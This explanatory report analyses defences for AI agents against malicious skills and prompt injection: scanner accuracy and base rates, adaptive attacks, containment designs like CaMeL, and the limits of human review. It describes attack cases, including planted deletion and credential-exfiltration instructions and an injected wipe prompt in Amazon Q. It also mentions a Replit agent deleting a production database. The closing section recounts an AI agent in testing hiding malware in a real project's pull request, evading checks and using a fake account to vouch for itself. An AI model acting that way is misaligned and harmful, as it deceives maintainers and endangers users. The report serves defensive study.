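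Pattern matching checks text and code against a list of suspicious patterns. One rule might flag any script that reads stored passwords and contacts an outside address, while another might flag any text that tells an agent to disregard its instructions. The method is fast, and a reviewer can see which rule caused an alarm. However, the rules flag every match regardless of its purpose. Liu and colleagues traced false alarms from Cisco's Skill Scanner to fake passwords in test files, routine clean-up commands and harmless library calls with dangerous-sounding names.

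Model-based classification asks a language model whether a component is malicious. The model can consider whether an action fits the component's stated purpose. For example, a deployment tool has good reason to run commands, but a document converter usually doesn't. However, the model has to read untrusted text, and according to *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), both planted instructions and innocent-sounding descriptions can mislead it.

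In a sandbox, testers run the component in isolation and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. This gives direct evidence of what the component does, but only during the test, so dormant malware can pass. A sandbox test of AIR's Stitch skill before AIR replaced the linked page would have found no problem, because nothing harmful was there yet.

All three methods work poorly when the harmful part is an ordinary sentence. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that says a project is deprecated and asks the agent to delete the working directory. A pattern matcher can't flag every mention of deletion without flagging many legitimate skills. A model may flag the request as odd, but the skill alone doesn't show whether the user still needs the project. A sandbox records the deletion only if the test agent follows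 the instruction, and someone still has to decide whether the deletion was legitimate.

Attackers can also split an attack across several files. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a skill's instructions ask the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each file on its own looks plausible for a troubleshooting tool. Wang and colleagues' scanner therefore extracts sensitive operations from every file and traces how data moves between them, so it can link the copied credentials to the upload.

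### Why most alarms can be false

Two measures describe a scanner's accuracy. Recall is the share of malicious components that it flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how rare malicious components are. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Assume that the other 98,223 are safe, and that a scanner catches 95 percent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. These error rates are assumptions, not measurements of any product. The precision is then

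P(malicious | alarm) = (0.95 × 157) / (0.95 × 157 + 0.05 × 98,223) ≈ 149 / (149 + 4,911) ≈ 0.03

Only about 3 percent of the alarms are correct. Catching every malicious skill would hardly raise that share, because almost all the alarms come from safe skills. For half the alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one safe skill in 660.

Base rates also explain much of the difference in precision that Liu and colleagues found between static tools, which read a skill without running it, and their own behavioural verification. They report a precision of at most 1.1 percent for the best static tool and 99.6 percent for their own method. The first figure is for the whole collection, where attacks are rare, and assumes that the tool caught every attack. The second comes from a test set of 300 skills, half of them malicious.

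That test set was also fairly easy. The malicious half came from skills their method had already confirmed, and the safe half came from skills that had matched no suspicious pattern, so the safe half probably contained few tools that resemble malware. On a balanced set, 99.6 percent precision implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.4 percent. At that rate, the full collection would produce about 390 false alarms and precision would be about 28 percent. Liu and colleagues also report an average of 0.6 false alarms in each fifth of the test set, which implies a rate of 2 percent and would lower precision in the full collection to about 7 percent. Both precision estimates are much higher than 1.1 percent.

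The high precision depended on many hours of expert work as well as on the sandbox. The researchers started each suspicious skill in several ways, including with requests that a language model had invented. For the 762 skills that showed a warning sign, the two reviewers studied the logs, read the code and compared the skill's behaviour with its documentation. They counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious, and 21 percent met that standard.

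Wang and colleagues achieved better precision on a real collection. Their scanner flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries, and a manual review confirmed 400 of these (65 percent) as malicious. In an earlier test of 200 skills, the scanner had wrongly flagged 5 percent of the safe ones. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms in the larger collection, but it raised only 220, a rate of about 0.15 percent. Perhaps the safe skills in the small test were unusually hard to classify.

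This result shows that the 3 percent in the worked example is not inevitable. But Wang and colleagues did the review themselves, and the registries had not yet confirmed their findings. The 620 alarms also don't show how many malicious skills the scanner missed.

### Results on benchmark attacks

Chen and colleagues tested a static scanner on 2,000 safe skills and 266 malicious ones covering 16 attack types. They made most of the malicious skills by inserting attacks into real ones. The scanner, which uses fixed rules and statistics instead of a language model, caught 62 percent of the malicious skills. It did best on attacks that leave traces in code, catching 93 percent of the skills that sent data to an outside server.

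The scanner caught none of the 11 skills that destroyed files or permissions on the user's computer, because they used the same commands as legitimate clean-up scripts. It caught five of the 12 prompt injections, but those five also contained code blocks that triggered its rules, so it apparently caught none written entirely in prose. The samples are small, so the true detection rate could be as high as 24 percent for destructive skills and between about 15 and 72 percent for prompt injections.

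In a much larger test, *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular safe ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from public registries and 27 from existing scanners' test files. A language model with its safety refusals removed wrote the other 3,214. The researchers had a coding agent run each generated skill in a sandbox and kept the skill only if the recorded activity or a second model's judgement confirmed the attack.

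They then ran nine scanners designed for skills, in 12 configurations. The last column below shows six of the results applied to the 98,380 skills in the worked example.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Safe skills wrongly flagged | Expected share of real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and a model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| Cisco, with a model | Rules and a model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.4% |
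| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| Snyk | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% |

The scanners that used a model caught far more attacks but also flagged many more safe skills. The safe skills were among ClawHub's most downloaded, and false-alarm rates could differ for less popular ones. VirusTotal's low false-alarm rate may be partly circular, because all 4,000 safe skills had passed ClawHub's security screening, which Wang and colleagues report uses VirusTotal.

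In tests by Guo and colleagues, Sentry's scanner in full mode caught 97.6 percent of the prompt-injection skills, so their results do not support their abstract's claim that the strongest scanner's performance "collapses" on prompt injection. Other scanners did much worse on prompt injection than on malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2 percent of the malicious-code skills but 74.8 percent of the prompt-injection skills, and Cisco's rules-only scanner caught 46.9 percent and 18.7 percent. AI-Infra-Guard caught only 35.8 percent of the skills that put biased or false content into an agent's answers, a kind of attack that leaves little trace in code.

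Guo and colleagues' method of confirming prompt injections may have favoured scanners that use a model. They relied mainly on a model's judgement and also accepted skills whose planted instruction the test agent had noticed and refused. Other models may also find these instructions easier to recognise. The pipeline discarded about a quarter of the prompt injections it generated because it could not confirm that they worked.

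The choice of attacks also affects which scanner scores best. On the 703 skills from public registries alone, VirusTotal caught 87.9 percent, four times its share on the full benchmark. Two accounts had published 81 percent of those skills, and most installed familiar kinds of malware that antivirus engines recognise. A company that chose VirusTotal because of that result would have weak protection against attacks written in prose.

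Guo and colleagues also tried 11 tools built for software packages or prompt injection. One of them, Attention Tracker, caught every malicious skill but flagged all 4,000 safe ones. No pairing of a package scanner with a prompt-injection defence gave a usable balance either, because the pairs that caught nearly every malicious skill often flagged most of the safe ones.

Kao and colleagues tested 18 defences on project README files. Twelve were scanners from the LLM Guard toolkit, which they class as rule-based, and six were language models. Eight of the scanners detected none of the planted instructions. Three flagged at least 90 percent of the files that contained planted instructions, but also 70 to 90 percent of the harmless files. The toolkit's dedicated prompt-injection scanner flagged 30 percent of both groups, so a flag did not help distinguish malicious files from harmless ones.

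The researchers asked each language model whether the README was safe. GPT-4o and o3 both flagged 90 percent of the files with a planted instruction and none of the harmless ones. When the instruction was on a linked page, GPT-4o flagged 30 percent and o3 flagged 10 percent, so a filter that checks only the file it is given can miss instructions that an agent will read when it follows a link.

Kao and colleagues conclude that neither kind of defence detects these attacks reliably without too many false alarms. This seems too pessimistic for instructions in the README itself, at least with GPT-4o and o3. But all the results are in round tenths, which suggests the groups were small. If there were only ten harmless files, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26 percent. All six models are now old, and Kao and colleagues acknowledge that a more detailed prompt might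 have worked better.

More recent work suggests that a good scanner does not need a large commercial model. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses small models that a company can run on its own computers, so the insurer would not have to send confidential code to an outside service. Ordinary software first lists the skill's sensitive operations. The model then infers what the skill should need to do for its stated purpose and judges whether the listed operations go beyond that.

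Their scanner achieved an F1 score of 0.905 on MalSkillBench, slightly above the 0.886 of Sentry's full mode. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The scanner's score fell to 0.807 on a benchmark built from Liu and colleagues' real-world cases. Attacks make up a much larger share of these test sets than they would of a registry, so the scores do not measure what fraction of alarms would be real in normal use.

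### Tests against attackers who adapt

The attacks in these benchmarks were finalized before the scanners were tested on them. A real attacker can run a public scanner on a draft attack and rewrite it until it passes. Guo and colleagues' system rewrote attacks that failed, but not attacks that a scanner had caught.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

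Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on the user's task. The first marks which text to trust, and the second repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, while attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. In a contest the researchers ran, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

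These rates do not predict how often a typical attack would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave themselves ample computing power to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A defence that takes days to break may still deter someone who would otherwise have copied an old attack. It offers less protection against an attacker who can reach thousands of victims with the same work, as the publisher of a popular skill could.

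Current models seem harder to attack. In Anthropic's 2026 figures, attack success rates were 2.0 percent against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 results, because the tasks differed and the limit of 15 attempts was probably much tighter. The replay of real GitHub attacks is even weaker evidence about adaptive attackers, since nobody rewrote the attacks that failed.

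### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. Developers have tried detecting attacks, training models to prioritize genuine instructions, and marking which parts of a prompt are data. In his view, all of these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He expects these methods to make attacks less likely, but advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

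He is especially doubtful of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Rewording is less of a problem for model-based filters, which recognise many variations but can still make mistakes. Removing hidden comments before an agent reads a page avoids the problem of rewording, but only for text in those comments.

David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but he considers language models inherently confusable. He also recommends logging what the model reads and does, because an attacker will probably need several attempts, and failed tool calls could give an early warning. There would be no such warning if the attacker had already perfected the attack on their own copy of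 the agent.

The main argument that better training or detection will be enough is that both have produced good results. Extra training made an OpenAI model better at resisting attempts to override its instructions, and The Decoder suggested, based on Anthropic's tests, that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers. One scanner catches 97.6 percent of skills that contain prompt injections, which would be hard to explain if harmful instructions looked just like harmless ones.

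These results don't contradict David C, who claims only that there is no guarantee. A model with no built-in boundary between instructions and data could still learn to tell them apart almost every time. Whether that is good enough depends partly on who is attacking. Suppose the insurer receives 50,000 claim letters a year, five of them contain a prompt injection, and each injection has a 2 percent chance of working. The insurer could expect one successful attack every ten years.

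That calculation fails if an attacker can test the wording first. The 2.0 percent is an average over many test cases, and an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it. In a supply chain, the attacker could put the same sentence into a skill that thousands of companies install, many of them running the same model.

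## Limiting what a compromised component can do

Scanners and better-trained models reduce the chance that an attack gets through. Containment limits the damage when one does. Roughly,

expected loss = number of attacks × share that get through × damage from each

An attacker who can practice on a copy of the agent may raise the second factor close to 1, but clever wording does not change the third factor if software outside the model sets the limit.

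The second factor can be high when an agent has broad access. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models a command line in an isolated container and planted instructions in the files and program output they would read. Attacks succeeded 19.6 percent of the time on average, ranging from 3.2 to 41.9 percent across models. On a subset with high attack success, a more cautious system prompt cut the rate from 58.2 to 14.3 percent, while filters designed for chatbots left it at about 44 percent. Many of the models are small or old, so the rates may not apply to the best current ones.

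*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three US universities and elsewhere, proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. A separate program, the reference monitor, checks each of the model's requests against a written policy before the request is carried out. It applies the same limits whether a bad request comes from a backdoor, a malicious skill or a mistake.

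### Permissions, sandboxes and ways to undo an action

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. In the LiteLLM case, running the Trivy scanner in its own environment would have kept the publishing credentials out of the attackers' reach.

A sandbox enforces such limits by restricting which files, programs and network addresses the agent can use. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that the software connecting a model to its tools does not necessarily provide a sandbox.

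Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. If the keys stolen through LiteLLM had been tokens that expired after 15 minutes, the attackers would have had to use them almost at once. OpenAI recommends tokens that work for only one task and one resource. It adds that stopping an agent may not cancel the tokens it already has, and cancelling a token does not stop work in progress, so responders have to do both.

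Limits on outbound connections make it harder to send out stolen data, but a single overlooked route can let it through. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could contact unknown addresses, but it ran a common network-testing command without approval. An attacker could use that command to send out passwords by including them in an address lookup.

Developers can also make some actions reversible. A coding agent can propose a change without merging it, and the insurer's payments system can hold each payment overnight so that staff can cancel it. This does not help with leaks, because nobody can undo a disclosure. OpenAI therefore suggests judging an agent by the most serious effect it can complete before a person or another system has to make an independent decision.

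### The three conditions for data theft

An agent is especially dangerous when it has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside world. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that an attacker can then plant an instruction in the text that makes the agent collect the private data and send it out. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents the attack, because it needs all three.

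Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. An agent may have at most two of the three properties in a session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers any change the agent makes, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

The insurer's assistant has all three. It reads claimants' letters, can search other customers' files and sends queries to the price-data company. The decision letter could also leak data, since a claimant could plant an instruction to include another customer's details in it.

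| What the insurer removes | How | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Clerks enter each claim in fixed fields, and the assistant never opens letters, invoices or reports | Much of the time saved, because clerks have to read the documents again |
| Private data | The assistant sees only the current claim and standard policy wording | Comparison with earlier claims, which can reveal fraud |
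| Ways to send data out | Drafts go only to clerks, and ordinary software sends the price server nothing but a part number and car model | Automatic replies, and price checks on repairs that do not fit the form |

The second option is incomplete because the current claim may include a medical report on someone else injured in the accident. The third probably costs the insurer least, but it does not prevent a fraudulent payment, so the insurer would still need a limit in the payments system or a clerk's approval.

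Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) argues that the Rule of Two has already failed in practice. In July 2025 an attacker used a GitHub pull request to insert a prompt into Amazon Q, a coding assistant, telling it to wipe the user's files and delete cloud resources. The article says this met only two of the three conditions, but Meta's third condition covers deletion. The example is a stronger objection if users treated the assistant's own prompt as trusted, as they probably did. The rule requires developers to sort inputs into trusted and untrusted, and a compromised supplier starts out in the trusted group.

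The article's other example, also from July 2025, did not involve an attacker. A coding agent from Replit deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records during a freeze on changes. Meta says its rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes, but denying the agent permission to delete the database would have prevented the deletion.

Noma Security, a vendor, examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. According to Help Net Security, half of the servers that could communicate externally also had untrusted input and access to sensitive data in the same set of tools. Security Boulevard reports that 76 percent of the servers in organisations had high-risk capabilities, and that 60 percent of servers and 57 percent of skills could change data or the state of a system.

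These figures describe what the tools can do, not how often they cause harm. An email server has to send email, and many changes to data are easy to reverse. The first figure may understate the risk, because an agent connected to several servers can have all three properties even if no single server does. The share of risky components does not establish Security Boulevard's conclusion that most enterprise agents could cause irreversible damage.

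### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

Many useful agents need all three properties. For these agents, researchers have designed systems that allow the use of untrusted text without letting it determine the agent's actions. The best known is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

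CaMeL uses a language model in two roles. The planner sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the documents. It writes a short program that sets out every step. The quarantined model reads the documents and extracts information, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.

Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to check claim 417 and draft a decision. The planner might write this plan:

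1. Fetch claim 417.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the part number and the repair cost.
3. Look up the market price of that repair.
4. If the cost is no more than 10 percent above the market price, draft an approval. Otherwise, refer the claim to a clerk.

A claimant may have hidden an instruction in the letter telling the model to send out other customers' files. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot send anything, and no step in the plan sends anything either. The interpreter stores the model's answer as a value and never passes it to the planner.

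This property is called control-flow integrity. Outside text can affect which branch of the plan runs (here, approval or referral), but it cannot add a step. The guarantee comes from the system's structure, so it does not depend on how well either model recognises attacks.

CaMeL's interpreter also labels each value with its source and who may read it, and tracks which values were used to produce others. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small program that permits or refuses the call. For example, a policy could keep medical-report text from reaching the price-data company, even if the plan included a query to that company.

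### What the restrictions cost

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks in which one agent delegated work to four others. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests ran with CaMeL's data policies switched off, and turning them on could have blocked more tasks.

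Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected problem can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that the planner anticipated. The planner also needs to know each tool's output format in advance, so the researchers had to add it to the tool descriptions.

They measured security on a separate set of tasks, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. Two older models account for most of that improvement. The rate without CaMeL was 36.1 percent for GPT-4.1 and 24.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 percent for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5.

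With GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed without measurably improving security. A developer could reasonably conclude from this result that a strong model no longer needs CaMeL, although the test used a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model evaluated in large-scale tests. The argument for CaMeL is that it also blocks injected instructions nobody has thought to test.

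Other measurements also show substantial drawbacks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to run the comparison, and its results depend heavily on details such as the tool descriptions. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. That test used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

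The design is harder to use for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for many possible screens. Its plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five on a standard test for agents that don't use the screen. The system retained at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models.

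### Extending the guarantee

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent never passed this text to its planner. But it copied the summary into its request to a third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider. The same delegated trust made the attack on Google's repository possible.

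Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This stopped the remaining attacks but lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average. The current software can still miss some indirect dependencies, so it is weaker than the design.

CaMeLoT checks a plan before any step runs. It maps the possible sequences of steps and tests them against rules about order, such as "never pay before checking the price". If a sequence breaks a rule, the planner receives it as an example and tries to repair the plan. Because the map simplifies loops, CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans. *SPA* (2026) addresses agents that reuse information from earlier requests, and hides that information from the planner too.

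### What containment leaves open

An attacker can still cause harm by putting false content into a permitted action. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. A policy that bans untrusted data from payments prevents the agent from doing the task, while one that allows such data lets anyone who can edit the website redirect the money. The insurer has the same problem with bank details on a garage's invoice and could solve it by paying only accounts it has confirmed separately.

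Foerster and colleagues showed that an attacker can also steer an agent towards a harmful branch of its plan. They put a fake cookie notice in an advert, and the agent clicked it because its plan included closing such notices. Honest errors get through too. If the price-data company started quoting prices without tax, CaMeL would follow its plan correctly but use the wrong prices.

Tracking data through an agent is difficult. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, point out that outside text can influence an agent even after a model has rephrased it, used it to make a decision or stored it in memory. Methods built to follow data through ordinary programs miss much of this influence. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing tracking methods slow agents down considerably and developers still need sound rules for when to relax a label.

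CaMeL's guarantee also assumes that the planner and everything it reads are trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as one of CaMeL's gaps. In a supply chain, tool descriptions are a bigger problem, because the planner has to read them and the publisher of an MCP server usually writes them. A poisoned description could change the plan, and so could a malicious skill if the planner used it as guidance. CaMeL would therefore protect the insurer better against claimants than against its own suppliers, unless the insurer wrote or checked the descriptions and skills itself.

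A planner that has a backdoor or misunderstands the request can also write a harmful plan, which the interpreter will follow. The policies may block some of the plan's steps, but only if they are strict enough. Noma often found agents running under a shared account with broad access, so anyone who hijacked an agent could reach everything the account could.

The sandbox can also have flaws. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped through shared infrastructure before attacking Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes that the model may attack the software that confines it, and recommends keeping that software small so there is less to attack.

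### Whether good architecture makes governance unnecessary

Supporters of containment can argue that it makes much of governance unnecessary. A payment limit works at any hour and does not depend on anyone's alertness or training. If engineers set it correctly once, continued oversight may seem to add little.

This argument works best for software with a fixed purpose. A phone app's developer can choose its permissions in advance because the app always does roughly the same job. An agent's job changes with each request, and an update may let a previously read-only tool change data. Someone has to review the permissions when this happens. Security On Screen's *NSA joins the ASD’s ACSC and others to release guidance* reports that security agencies from several countries recommend introducing agents gradually, with explicit accountability and continued monitoring.

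Some limits also require a judgement about what the organisation wants. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the payment limit, but renewal would commit the company to a new contract. To prevent this, someone would have to decide beforehand that signing contracts is outside the agent's task.

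Even if a limit works perfectly, the risk it allows may not be worth taking. Suppose the insurer lets its assistant approve up to 50 claims a day, each worth no more than £500, without a clerk. If a clerk costs £24 an hour and spends ten minutes on each claim, this saves £200 a day, or £50,000 over 250 working days. A hijacked assistant could pay out £25,000 in one day, so two such days a year would cancel the saving. A lower limit would reduce the possible loss but send more claims back to clerks. The people who answer for the insurer's losses have to choose the limit that the software enforces.

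Containment reduces the number of decisions people have to make, since one well-chosen limit can replace thousands of individual approvals. But organisations still have to decide to switch on the controls they have, and they don't always do so. Almost none of the public OpenClaw configurations in Zhang and colleagues' survey used the controls that work against self-spreading instructions. The survey doesn't show whether training or closer oversight would have changed that.

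## What human reviewers catch and miss

Even a well-contained system leaves some decisions to people, such as whether to release a large payment. A person can vet a component before an organisation adopts it, review a proposed change to software, or approve an agent's action just before it happens. Someone who does one of these tasks well may do another badly. A reviewer vetting a skill can spend an hour on it, read every file and run it in a sandbox, while one approving an agent's command may give it a few seconds and see little besides the command.

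### Vetting a component

Kao and colleagues found that an agent often obeyed instructions planted in README files, and they also tested whether people would notice them. They gave 15 participants three files each, and nobody identified a planted instruction. In 24 of the 45 reviews, the participant reported nothing abnormal. In 18, they complained only about grammar or unnatural phrasing. In the other three, they had a vague sense that something was inappropriate or dangerous.

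The researchers asked participants to find sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal to make the document clearer or more complete. They did not ask anyone to look for attacks, because a security warning would have made people more suspicious than they normally are. The study therefore measures whether people notice an attack while thinking about something else. That is probably close to how a developer skims a setup page, but it gives little evidence of how a security reviewer would perform, which Kao and colleagues leave to future work.

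The participants were aged 23 to 30 and came from one European university, and most were graduate students with technical backgrounds. None of the 15 detected an instruction, but that result is still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with up to 18 percent of similar readers spotting at least one in three files. The paper's claim that the instructions are "undetectable by humans" in natural conditions is too strong for such a small sample.

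The two experts who reviewed 762 suspicious skills for Liu and colleagues knew they were looking for attacks and had logs showing what each skill had done when it ran. They confirmed about one in five as malicious. The rate in the full collection was one in 627, so earlier screening had made attacks about 130 times more common among the skills they reviewed.

The reviewers agreed on most skills, though the reported figures are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues give an agreement rate of 94.5 percent, which would mean about 42 disagreements among 762 skills, but they mention only nine. The reviewers resolved all nine only after looking at more evidence, such as network recordings of stolen credentials leaving the machine. The study cannot show how often the reviewers were wrong, because it defined a malicious skill as one they judged malicious.

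The two studies differ in the reviewers' expertise, instructions and evidence, and in how common attacks were, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The logs were probably important, because a reviewer who sees only the text must guess what an agent would do with it.

### Approving an agent's actions

When Anthropic introduced an automatic approval mode for Claude Code in 2026, it reported that users had been approving 93 percent of permission requests. This doesn't show that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. Judging the users would require knowing how many harmful requests they approved.

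The task is hard because bad requests are rare. Suppose a reviewer at the motor insurer handles 200 approval requests a day and one in 10,000 is bad. The reviewer would see a bad request once every 50 working days on average, and would have a 37 percent chance of seeing none in a given 50 days. At ten seconds per request, the reviewer would spend about 28 hours checking for every bad request that appeared.

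People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. In the insurer's example, bad requests are a hundred times rarer than that, but reviewing payment requests is a different task from searching images, and the miss rate might not keep rising.

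The insurer could add one harmless test request to each day's queue. In a year of 250 working days, the reviewer would see 250 tests and about five real bad requests. If the reviewer caught 200 of the tests, the insurer could estimate the detection rate at 80 percent, give or take five points. Five real cases would be too few for a useful estimate. The reviewer would also see bad requests more often, but the tests help only if they resemble real attacks.

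Another way to reduce the burden is to let one approval cover many actions, but users then don't get to review the later ones. In the "always allow" test of Claude Code that Infosecurity Magazine reported, the user's skill made no difference because the user never saw the second request. Anthropic replied that the setting worked as documented, which is a fair description of the product, but users then have to foresee what a server might request later. A narrower permission, for one file or one session, would limit the damage but require more prompts.

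Some users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They may have moved from checking every step to stepping in when they notice a problem. That can work for coding mistakes, which someone can correct later, but a password may be stolen before anyone interrupts.

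### When a second check helps

Suppose a scanner misses 10 percent of malicious components and a human reviewer misses 20 percent. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(scanner misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the scanner missed)

If a scanner misses 10 percent of attacks, a human reviewer misses 20 percent, and their errors are independent, then 2 percent of attacks get past both (0.10 × 0.20). If the reviewer misses half of the attacks that the scanner missed, 5 percent get past both. If the reviewer accepts everything the scanner passes, 10 percent get past both, and the reviewer adds no protection.

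The result also depends on who can block a component. In many organisations, reviewers look only at what the scanner has flagged and can overrule it. The scanner misses 10 percent of malicious components and reviewers wrongly clear 20 percent of the rest, so 28 percent get through, compared with 10 percent for the scanner alone.

| Arrangement | Malicious components that pass |
|---|---|
| Both check everything independently, and either can block | 2% |
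| The reviewer accepts whatever the scanner passes and blocks the rest | 10% |
| The reviewer sees only flagged components and can clear them | 28% |

Liu and colleagues used the last arrangement, which suited their aim of avoiding accusations against innocent authors. A company that wants to keep out malicious components has more reason to block a component when either check flags it, although it will then reject more safe ones.

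The assumption of independence is often wrong because people tend to trust a machine's output too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that alerted them to important events but occasionally missed one. These students responded to 59 percent of the events the computer missed, compared with 97 percent for students without the computer.

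Incorrect AI suggestions affect experts too, though experience helps. In a study published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group chose the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

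These experiments concern gauges and X-rays, so the percentages may not carry over to software. They do suggest that having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the scanner's would be an easy precaution. This would not help with attacks that are hard for both the reviewers and the scanner to recognise.

### The malicious change to myNetwork

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and people resisted. The UK AI Security Institute was testing several models' hacking skills on simulated networks. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that it could reach a machine in the simulation by infecting myNetwork, a network-scanning program on GitHub unrelated to the test.

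According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), an AI agent proposed a working bug fix with a hidden program that would download malware. The agent designed the program not to run during automated checks, where somebody might have noticed it. If the maintainer had accepted the change, the malware could have infected the computers of people working on the project and anyone who later downloaded the installers.

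The first person to object was an outsider, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who had been looking for projects to contribute to after more than 20 companies turned him down for internships. He posted a public warning that the change contained malware. The agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair," according to Constantin (2026), *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. It replaced the malicious code with new versions and rewrote the record of its earlier changes. It also opened a second account, where it posed as a user of the program and vouched for the change. The Hacker News adds that the agent then used its first account to thank this supposed user for checking the code independently.

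A maintainer counting opinions would have found two accounts in favour and one against, but the same agent controlled both supporting accounts. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess" himself (republished by Carrier Management, 2026). He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment and asking Claude to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The maintainer then closed the request for security reasons, after the agent had kept trying for 34 hours.

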